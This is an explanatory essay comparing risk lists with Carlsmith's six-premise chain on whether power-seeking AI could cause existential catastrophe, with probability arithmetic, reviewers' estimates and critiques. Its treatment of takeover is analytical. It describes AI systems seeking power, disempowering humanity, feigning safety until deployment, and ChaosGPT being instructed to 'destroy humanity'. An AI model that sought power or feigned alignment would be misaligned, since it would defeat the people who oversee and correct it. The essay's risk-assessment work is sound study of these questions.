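# Risk lists and premise chains as arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe

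## The two forms of argument and the probability they rest on

Researchers who argue that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe tend either to list sources of danger or to set out a series of premises and estimate the probability that all of them hold. Much of this work concerns existential catastrophe, an event that drastically and permanently reduces the value of humanity's possible future. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent loss of human influence over the future also counts.

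*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) provides a well-known list from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It sorts the dangers into four categories: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It gives no probability for any of them.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues instead from six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and that understand what power would let them do; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in highly damaging ways; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless; and (6) that outcome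 is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability and multiplies these to get a roughly 5% chance that all six are true. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

A *risk list* is a set of categories of danger, usually without probabilities. A *premise chain* is an argument whose premises must all be true, where each premise has a probability given that the earlier ones are true. A document can contain elements of both. In their chapter on rogue AIs, Hendrycks and colleagues give three "plausible but not certain" premises about power-seeking AI, drawing heavily on Carlsmith's report. They don't assign probabilities to the premises, so a reader can see which claims matter but can't calculate how likely they are to all be true.

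### Conditional probability and conjunction

The numbers in a premise chain are conditional probabilities. P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a die, whose probability of landing 1, given that it lands odd, is 1/3. Without that information, the probability would be 1/6. P(A|B) can differ from P(B|A). The probability that the die lands odd, given that it lands 1, is 1.

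The standard formula is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than zero.

For the die, that is 1/6 divided by 1/2. Philosophers disagree about whether the formula defines conditional probability or merely describes it. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, notes that some, most prominently Alan Hájek, treat conditional probability as the more basic notion. Premise chains at least resemble Hájek's picture in practice, since Carlsmith judges the conditional probabilities directly and calculates the joint probability of all six premises from them.

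To do that he needs the formula turned around. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), the probability of a *conjunction*, which is a statement that two or more things are all true. Applying the same step to a third condition gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B).

Here is an example with invented numbers. Heavy rain falls above a river town this week with probability 0.5. If it does, the river spills over the levee with probability 0.4. If both happen, the water reaches the town center with probability 0.9. The probability that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

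This calculation does not assume that the conditions are independent. Heavy rain makes an overflow more likely, and the figure of 0.4 already accounts for that. Multiplying unconditional probabilities instead would give the wrong answer. Suppose that in a week without heavy rain the levee would overflow with probability only 0.02. Its overall probability of overflowing is then 0.21, and using 0.21 in place of 0.4 lowers the answer to about 0.09, half the correct value. This mistake is easy to make when the premises concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, because the estimator has to imagine a world in which the earlier premises have already come true.

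A conjunction is never more likely than its least likely member. Every week in which all three flood conditions hold is also a week in which the levee overflows, so the full sequence cannot have a probability above 0.21. Multiplication gives the same ceiling, because every factor lies between 0 and 1 and so cannot raise the product. A single premise at 10% therefore caps the chain at 10%, however confident the estimator is about the rest.

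Each factor also needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that in a causal sequence from an AI failure to the end of civilization, support for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, good evidence that AI systems misbehave in tests bears on a premise about misbehavior, but it is much less informative about whether people could stop the consequences from spreading.

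### Disjunction and overlap

A *disjunction* is a statement that at least one of several things is true. For two events that can happen together, the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

We subtract the probability of both events because simple addition double-counts the cases in which both happen. Suppose the town center can also flood because a dam fails, with probability 0.10. Heavy rain strains both the dam and the levee, so the two floods tend to occur together; say the probability of both is 0.05. The probability that the center floods in at least one of these ways is 0.18 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.23, whereas simple addition would give 0.28.

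The overlap has to be judged separately, because the two individual probabilities do not determine it. If the two floods were independent, the overlap would be 0.018 and the total about 0.26. If they could never happen in the same week, the overlap would be zero and adding the two probabilities would give the correct total. With three events, one adds the three probabilities, subtracts the three pairwise overlaps, and then adds back the probability that all three occur. A list of four entries has eleven overlaps: six pairs, four triples and the case in which all four happen.

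Even without knowing how much the risks on a list overlap, we can bound the probability that at least one of them occurs. It is at least as high as the probability of the most likely risk and no higher than the sum of all the risks' probabilities. For example, if four risks each have a probability of 5%, the probability that at least one occurs is between 5% and 20%.

Two kinds of risk model are named after these operations. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, calls a model conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions to occur together, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. Carlsmith's argument is its example of a conjunctive model. The entry describes both kinds as simplifications, since a real disaster might occur if two conditions hold together or if a third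 holds alone.

A conjunctive model can produce a higher probability than a disjunctive one. Six premises at 95% each multiply to about 74%, while four routes at 1% each total at most 4%. The form of an argument determines how the input probabilities combine, but those probabilities have to be estimated separately.

### Why a risk list is not yet a disjunctive model

Most risk lists neither consist of entries that are each sufficient for the catastrophe nor give a probability for each entry. The rule for disjunctions requires both. A list such as malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs therefore shouldn't be read as a disjunction just because it looks like one at first.

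The first requirement is sufficiency, which an AI race does not meet. If someone thinks it 80% likely that companies or countries will race to build advanced AI, and enters that figure into the rule for disjunctions, the total probability of catastrophe comes out to at least 80%. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a race might end without any disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a race could do its damage through other categories. For example, a company in a hurry spends less on information security, its system leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. Here the race is a *risk factor*, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely but is not a complete way for one to happen. The complete causal sequence, from the hurried company to the disaster, is a *route*. Only routes belong in the rule, so the entry should be something like "an AI race leads to a catastrophe",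 with a probability for that whole claim.

The gap remains even when an author explicitly intends a disjunction. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes looking for paths of the form "A or B or C", where "any one of them happening could have bad consequences". The word "could" allows for A happening without harming humanity, in which case the probability of A is not the probability that A causes a catastrophe. The alternatives may also overlap. In Sotala (2016), *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, an earlier post on how AIs might gain a decisive advantage over humans, he says that his four scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful.

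Some researchers have supplied part of what is missing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart for each risk, which traces one example scenario from its sources to concrete harms. The flowcharts are deliberately not quantitative. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* comes closer to a model. For each misuse scenario, it rates how likely the scenario is, given a baseline picture of the future, and how likely existential catastrophe is if the scenario occurs. If those ratings were probabilities, each entry on the list would contain a short premise chain. Multiplying the two would give the probability that the scenario occurs and ends in existential catastrophe, which is the number that the rule for disjunctions requires.

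Few lists give probabilities for the risks they name. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes most research on catastrophic AI risk as still primarily qualitative and finds few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. Readers therefore can't add up the headings of a typical list, or conclude that more headings mean more risk, because the list doesn't give the probabilities they would need.

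### When two totals are comparable

If someone assigns probabilities to the items on a risk list and calculates a total, it can be compared with Carlsmith's only if both figures are for the same outcome by the same deadline, under the same assumptions.

The arguments use similar terms for different outcomes. Carlsmith estimates the probability of existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues also cover disasters that would devastate vast numbers of people but from which humanity could recover. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An existential catastrophe need not kill that many. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, and they point out that permanent disempowerment is compatible with survival and even material prosperity.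 A bloodless but permanent loss of human control would count as a catastrophe for Carlsmith but not for Sotala, while a pandemic that killed fifty million people and then ended would count only for Sotala.

Deadlines cause subtler trouble, because two figures can match by accident. Carlsmith's original estimate was about 5% by 2070, and he notes that later dates would push it up. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% when a survey asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question had no deadline. It also covered every way in which AI might bring the outcome about, whereas Carlsmith considers only AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions. A consistent respondent who answered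 5% to the survey would therefore have to answer 5% or less to Carlsmith's question, and quite possibly a lot less. (The choice of average matters here as well. The mean answer in the same survey was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.)

One person's estimates can give two different totals, depending on what is assumed. Carlsmith puts his first premise, that building the relevant systems becomes feasible by 2070, at 65%. His estimates imply a total of about 5% without assuming that premise, and about 8% if it is assumed true (own arithmetic, dividing the original product by 0.65). A critic who compares the lower figure with someone else's estimate of the danger "once we have such systems" may see a disagreement where there is none. The Center on Long-Term Risk ratings are all conditional in a similar way, since each takes the baseline scenario as given.

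All three differences can occur at once. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, posting as So8res (2022), puts the probability of ruin from artificial general intelligence at more than 90% "in our lifetimes". Much of the gap between this and Carlsmith's 5% is surely disagreement. But "ruin" is not the outcome Carlsmith defines, "our lifetimes" may run well past 2070 for younger readers, and Carlsmith's figure leaves out catastrophes that do not center on power-seeking AI. Even for power-seeking AI, he calls his totals lower bounds, since such a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. We cannot tell from the two published numbers how much of the gap would remain if both men answered the same question.

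## How a premise chain produces an estimate

Carlsmith's chain concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A planning system is also strategically aware if its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist but makes no plans would not be an APS system.

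The chain also needs a standard of safety. Carlsmith calls a system practically aligned if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it would actually receive in use. This is a weaker standard than full alignment, which would have to hold for any input the system could receive.

With those terms, the chain runs as follows. The last column is own arithmetic.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
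|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practically aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
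| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's investigations and expert opinion. He does not defend it in his report and invites readers to substitute their own number.

He assigns premise 2 a probability of 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks people will want AI to do. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, then there are incentives to build flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. The other 20% mostly covers futures in which collections of specialized systems do the work and nobody needs an APS system.

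Carlsmith gives premise 3 a probability of 40%. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, but thinks testing and strong selection against visible misbehavior might be enough to make a system practically aligned. A misaligned system could pretend to be safe until it is deployed, but he considers that a fairly specific behavior, and one developers will probably be watching for.

He puts premise 4 at 65% because he thinks that if dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, the less responsible actors will start using them and others will feel pressure to keep up. He doesn't go higher because he expects smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

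Carlsmith gives premise 5 a probability of 40%. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the disempowerment of nearly everyone, but he thinks a world that had already let that much damage happen would be in serious trouble. He puts premise 6 at 95% because he thinks an unintended and permanent loss of human power would very likely ruin much of the future's value, though he says he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

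The running column includes estimates that can't be worked out from the final 5% alone. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. If it does, the chance of existential catastrophe is 38% (0.40 × 0.95), so he thinks humanity would more likely than not avoid existential catastrophe even then.

### How firm the 5% is

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and gives several reasons not to rely on them. One is that the total is only a lower bound. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". The adjusted total would still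 leave out catastrophes without misaligned power-seeking, such as ones in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

The total is also very sensitive to the inputs. When Carlsmith entered low-end and high-end values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Moderate differences of opinion are enough to cover that range, since six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% multiply to about 40% (own arithmetic). Carlsmith reports that even his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations are fresh in his mind. Adding a point or two for unusual scenarios makes little difference compared with this variation.

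Two of his doubts apply to the whole exercise. The scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such detailed visions of the future are usually wrong in ways nobody discussed beforehand. He also notes that the people he talks with most about AI risk are mostly already worried about it. He has tried to allow for both in his numbers but thinks this is difficult.

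In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% but did not give new values for the premises. Raising each of the first five by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would produce 10%. Raising only premise 3, from 40% to 78%, would also produce 10% (own arithmetic). The first change would mean slightly more worry about each of the five premises, while the second would mean a large change of view about how hard it is to make AI systems safe. Without the revised values, a reader cannot tell which premises account for the higher estimate.

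Carlsmith tried to check whether the number of premises was affecting his answer by writing a version with three:

1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 (65%).
2. Practically aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

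The product is again about 5%. The alignment premise falls from 40% to 35% because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive. If strong incentives are 80% likely and the premise has a 40% probability with them, the overall 35% implies a 15% probability without them, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35 (own arithmetic).

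The match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and doubts that rewording them does much to remove bias. He also tried versions phrased in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and these agree with the original too. The short version is not quite consistent with the long one. It has fewer conditions, so it includes every case in the long version plus some others, and its total should be at least as high. Before rounding, however, its total is 4.55%, against 5.14% for the long version. The difference is well within the noise he describes, but it shows that he reached the two sets of numbers partly by intuition.

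### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft, and twelve of them agreed to publish their comments and numbers. The table below arranges them by their stated totals. The products are own arithmetic. (A later round, in which 21 superforecasters answered a similar survey, is not included.)

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
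|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | none given | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.0005% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% | 2% |
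| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
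| Soares | 85% | not used | 95%, given premise 1 only | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together | | | 76.7% | >77% |

Two premises explain nearly all of the gap between Thorstad's total and those of everyone who gave 0.4% or more. His total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. His 0.1% for alignment difficulty is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his 0.5% for disempowerment is 80 times lower. If he used Carlsmith's numbers for those two premises and kept his own for the other four, his total would be about 0.7%, higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's (own arithmetic). Thorstad is more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. His main objections were that the report needed a better argument for expecting AI systems to seek power, and that he thought permanent disempowerment was unlikely.

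The second anonymous reviewer's estimate is also tiny because of the last two premises. That row is hard to interpret because the public summary notes a possible misunderstanding of premise 6.

Elsewhere the spread comes from moderate disagreements that compound. Aschenbrenner assigns premises 2, 3 and 4 the same probabilities as Carlsmith. He is less confident about feasibility by 2070 (25% instead of 65%), about disempowerment (20% instead of 40%) and about whether disempowerment would be catastrophic (50% instead of 95%). Each difference lowers the total by a factor of 1.9 to 2.6, and together they lower it nearly tenfold. He has a separate reason for each. He expects slower progress, thinks people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily under most conditions, and suspects that the values of any uncorrected systems would be only subtly wrong and might even be better than human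 ones.

Reviewers can also agree on the total while disagreeing sharply about the premises. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both state a total of 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070 (10%) but that a trillion-dollar failure is nearly certain if the first three premises hold (95%). The anonymous reviewer gives APS systems 90%, but gives the failure only 10% because they are optimistic that warnings and feedback would prevent failures on that scale. If someone built an APS system next year, Wallace would have to raise his total about tenfold, while the anonymous reviewer would barely need to change theirs.

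The last two columns help show whether the reviewers checked their arithmetic against an overall judgment. The form let them state a total that they had not calculated from the premises. Of the eleven reviewers whose numbers we can multiply, ten stated a total very close to the product. Independent gut judgments would be unlikely to match the products so closely, so most of these reviewers probably multiplied, or adjusted the premises until the product looked right. In either case, their totals add little information beyond the premises, so the close match is not evidence that multiplying gives the right answer.

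Kokotajlo is the exception. His probabilities for the premises multiply to about 44%, but he states 65%, so he must have judged the total in some other way. The two figures may be consistent, since Carlsmith's premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. Kokotajlo also worried that estimating in many stages distorts the result, and he argued for giving some weight to people more pessimistic than himself. Lifland's answers show the effect of the missing routes more clearly, because he gives 30% for the chain and roughly 35% to 40% for existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.

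### What uncertainty about the premises does to the total

The mean of the twelve stated totals is about 17%, while the median is under 3% (own arithmetic, counting Soares as 77%). A few high estimates pull the mean up, and the very low ones can't pull it down much because no probability can go below zero. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker, Bates argues that we should expect this lopsided distribution whenever people multiply uncertain premises.

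The mechanism is easiest to see with two premises. Suppose you think 10% and 90% are equally plausible probabilities for each. The four possible combinations have products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the median is 9% and the mean is 25%. A high value for one premise cannot make up for a low value for the other. Bates gives an example closer to Carlsmith's chain. Six premises at 60% multiply to about 5%, but four at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth premise cannot raise that total.

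Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's chain, but took the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as given, set no deadline, and added the condition that nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task. The average answers were 97% for incentives, 73% for alignment difficulty, 63% for the absence of a catastrophic task, 85% for exposure to inputs that let the system do great damage, 57% for disempowerment and 87% for existential catastrophe. These multiply to 18.7%.

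A computer simulation then picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another random answer to the second, and so on through the chain, and multiplied the six answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates concludes that the risk from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3%, and gives 1.6% as the headline figure.

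That 1.6% is a geometric mean, which very small values pull down strongly. The simple mean of the same simulated totals was about 9.6%, and it seems the better choice for deciding how likely the catastrophe is. In the example with two premises, if there were 100 worlds for each of the four combinations, catastrophe would happen in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of the 400. The probability would be 25%, even though 300 of the worlds had a risk of 9% or less. A geometric mean makes more sense for combining different people's forecasts, but the result is then a summary of opinion and doesn't describe how often catastrophe would happen across possible worlds. Bates concedes that the choice is debatable and puts more weight on the shape of the distribution than on 1.6%.

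The simulation also mixes answers from different people, which lowers the simple mean if pessimists about one premise tend to be pessimists about the others. Suppose one respondent says 90% for each of two premises and another says 10% for each. Their own totals are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers adds two combinations at 9%, which neither respondent believes, and the mean drops to 25%. In the survey, multiplying each respondent's own answers instead of mixing them raises the simple mean from 9.6% to about 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. In the reviewers' table, Kokotajlo gives every premise at least 75%, so a random mixture that combines one of his answers with one of Thorstad's does not represent any reviewer's view.

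Unlike Carlsmith's reviewers, the survey respondents gave a direct estimate as well as six answers to multiply. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while multiplication gave 18.7%. Among self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Bates considers the two methods roughly in agreement, though the direct estimate was higher in both cases. This gap could arise even if each person's direct estimate equalled the product of their six answers, because the average of those products can exceed the product of the average answers, as the two imaginary respondents show.

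The experts differed most from the other respondents on disempowerment, at 76% against 57% for the full group. Bates attributes almost all of the difference in the totals to this premise. But substituting the experts' figure into the full group's chain raises its product from 18.7% to about 25%, a little over half of the way to the experts' 29.6% (own arithmetic). Smaller differences on the other premises account for the rest.

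The skew remains despite the objections. When Bates ran the simulation on the original estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, low totals again outnumbered high ones. When the inputs varied by no more than 1% from Carlsmith's own numbers, the skew almost disappeared, as expected if wide uncertainty causes it. A mean of 10% can therefore describe someone who thinks the risk is probably tiny but possibly enormous, as well as someone who is fairly sure it is about 10%. The essay concludes that finding out which kind of world we are in deserves more effort than refining the average.

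### Accepting or rejecting the premises without numbers

A philosopher can also treat Carlsmith's premises as steps in an ordinary argument and accept or reject each one, as David Thorstad, who gave the lowest total among the reviewers, does in two papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) keeps the six premises but gives each a short label and turns each into an unconditional claim about what will happen by 2070. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) uses the same restatement.

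Premise 4 illustrates the effect of the second change. Carlsmith estimates how likely AI systems are to seek power with very damaging results, assuming that premises 1 to 3 are true. Thorstad's version states that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. That can be true only if such systems exist, so the doubts about earlier premises now lower the probability of this one too. On Carlsmith's numbers, it falls from 65% to the 13.5% in the running column. Anyone who multiplied the six figures in that column would count the doubt about premise 1 six times and get about 0.003% instead of 5% (own arithmetic). Thorstad's papers avoid this error because he doesn't multiply. His version gives us reason to accept its conclusion only if we have reason to accept every premise.

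An objector then needs to defeat only one premise. Thorstad lists several possible objections. Perhaps nobody will be able to build systems this powerful by 2070, or nobody with the means to do so will have a strong incentive. Perhaps the worst forms of disempowerment won't occur. Or perhaps a future without humanity would not be a catastrophe, because adding happy people to the world does not make it better, or because our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Defeating the argument may therefore tell us little about the danger. Someone who accepts the last objection can still think it likely that AI systems will take power from everyone alive, because they have rejected only the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe.

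Thorstad's own objection concerns alignment difficulty and power-seeking. The usual case for both rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue it. Thorstad replies that money is useful for many of his goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that supporting Carlsmith's conclusion requires showing that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

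He finds the evidence for it thin. Researchers have found many AI systems that learned the wrong goal, such as one trained to open chests with keys that instead learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But many of these systems were very simple, and none of their mistakes came near the scale the argument requires. Language models seem to understand instructions much better. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old worry that a powerful AI would take a careless instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about how such an AI would act, since Carlsmith's concern includes systems that give reassuring answers until they no longer need to.

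The 2026 paper concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A reader who agrees should lower the probability of premise 4 in Carlsmith's chain, and perhaps of premise 3, by an amount that depends on what other support remains. Cutting premise 4 from 65% to 20%, for instance, would reduce the total to about 1.6% (own arithmetic). The product would fall to zero only if the reader were certain that a premise is false, and even then catastrophe could come by routes outside the chain. A gap in the argument for a premise also does not justify a number as low as the 0.1% that Thorstad gave alignment difficulty in his review. For that, he would need positive evidence that practically aligned systems will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones.

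## What a risk list claims and what it leaves open

An objector can defeat Carlsmith's argument by rejecting one premise. A risk list is harder to refute because its entries don't depend on one another. Someone who thinks AI systems will never seek power can dismiss the risk of rogue AIs and still worry about terrorists using AI to design a virus. But a list is harder to refute partly because it claims less, and its entries may not all make the same kind of claim.

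### The four categories and how likely they are

Hendrycks and colleagues call their four categories "risk sources" and describe each as a different type of cause. Malicious use is intentional, the AI race is environmental or structural, organizational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs are internal. The list includes an intention, a competitive pressure, an institutional failing and a way that a system behaves. Hendrycks kept the same four categories in a later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*.

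The 2023 paper says that some of the catastrophes on its list are more likely than others and that some are incompatible with each other, so it doesn't predict that all of them will happen. Each chapter also comments on likelihood, but the chapters use different measures.

For malicious use, it is easy to document that some people want to cause a catastrophe. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world, attacked the Tokyo subway with poison, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent researched nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. It remains uncertain whether AI will give such people the means to succeed.

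Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing millions is proportional to the number of people able to make the pathogen. They cite an estimate of 30,000 such people and expect that AI assistants could raise the number by orders of magnitude. If it rose to 3 million, the risk would be 100 times higher on their assumption (own arithmetic). But they don't give a starting risk, and a hundredfold increase could mean going from one in a million to one in 10,000, or from one in a thousand to one in ten. The assumption also holds only if newcomers are as likely to attack as today's experts, and newcomers might be more or less likely.

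The chapter on the AI race comes closest to a ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that nobody managed to halt the AI races. This puts one category first but doesn't order the other three, and it is compatible with a total risk of 2% or 60%. None of the percentages in the chapter is an estimate of the danger from AI. The 10% chance of losing control of weaponized AI and the 99% chance of losing a war are hypothetical figures that illustrate why a military leader might accept a risk of extinction. President Kennedy's reported odds of "somewhere between one out of three and even" referred to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

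Hendrycks and colleagues use their most confident language for organizational accidents. They call these accidents inevitable, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems make accidents normal. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger exploded after the space race had mostly ended, and that a Soviet military laboratory was under little competitive pressure in 1979 when it leaked anthrax that killed at least 66 people. These cases justify a separate category because they show that disasters can happen without a race or a malicious actor.

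Hendrycks and colleagues treat accidents as nearly certain, but they don't show that an AI catastrophe is inevitable, and they leave open how often an accident would lead to one. At OpenAI, for example, researchers once reversed the sign of a reward by mistake, and the model they were training learned overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text. That accident had little consequence. Hendrycks and colleagues want organizations to stop accidents from growing into catastrophes, and they note that some operators of nuclear reactors and aircraft carriers succeed at this.

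The chapter on rogue AIs is the most hedged. Hendrycks and colleagues call its mechanisms "more speculative" than those in the earlier chapters, and they call goal drift, in which an AI system's goals change over time, the most speculative. But they also expect power-seeking to emerge sometimes unless developers deliberately work against it. "Speculative" describes the quality of the evidence, and an outcome can be likely even when the evidence for it is thin, so the label doesn't mean that rogue AIs are less likely than the other risks.

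### Three lists in current use

More recent lists also leave out probabilities but sort the dangers differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for policymakers under a mandate from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and it sorts risks by how the harm arises. Malicious use covers criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labor market and on human autonomy. The report doesn't rank the risks, but it separates those that have already caused documented harm from those that remain uncertain and could be severe.

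*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database based at MIT, is the largest collection and is compiled from other people's lists. Its March 2026 version contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. One scheme classifies the risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The other sorts them by type of harm into seven domains, such as discrimination, misinformation or misuse.

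The repository's percentages measure how often researchers mention a risk, so a rarely mentioned risk might still be likely. The welfare of AI systems appears in 3% of the 74 source frameworks, or roughly two, and risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7%, or roughly five (own arithmetic). Slattery and colleagues treat these low figures as a sign that future lists may need wider coverage.

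The third list has a regulatory purpose. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on catastrophic dangers, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. It sorts risks into five types by what they threaten: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies that sign must use these types to look for risks from their own models. They must also always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

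The list gives no probabilities, but each company must estimate the probability and severity of every risk it identifies. It can use percentages and sums in euros, or words such as "moderate". Companies must also judge whether the overall risk from a model is acceptable. Verbal ratings make that difficult, because nobody can add one "moderate" risk to two "unlikely" ones.

| List | How its authors sort the risks | Number of categories | Probabilities or ranks |
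|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Type of cause | 4 | No probabilities; AI races named as the most likely cause of existential catastrophe |
| Bengio and colleagues | How the harm arises | 3, containing 8 risks | Neither |
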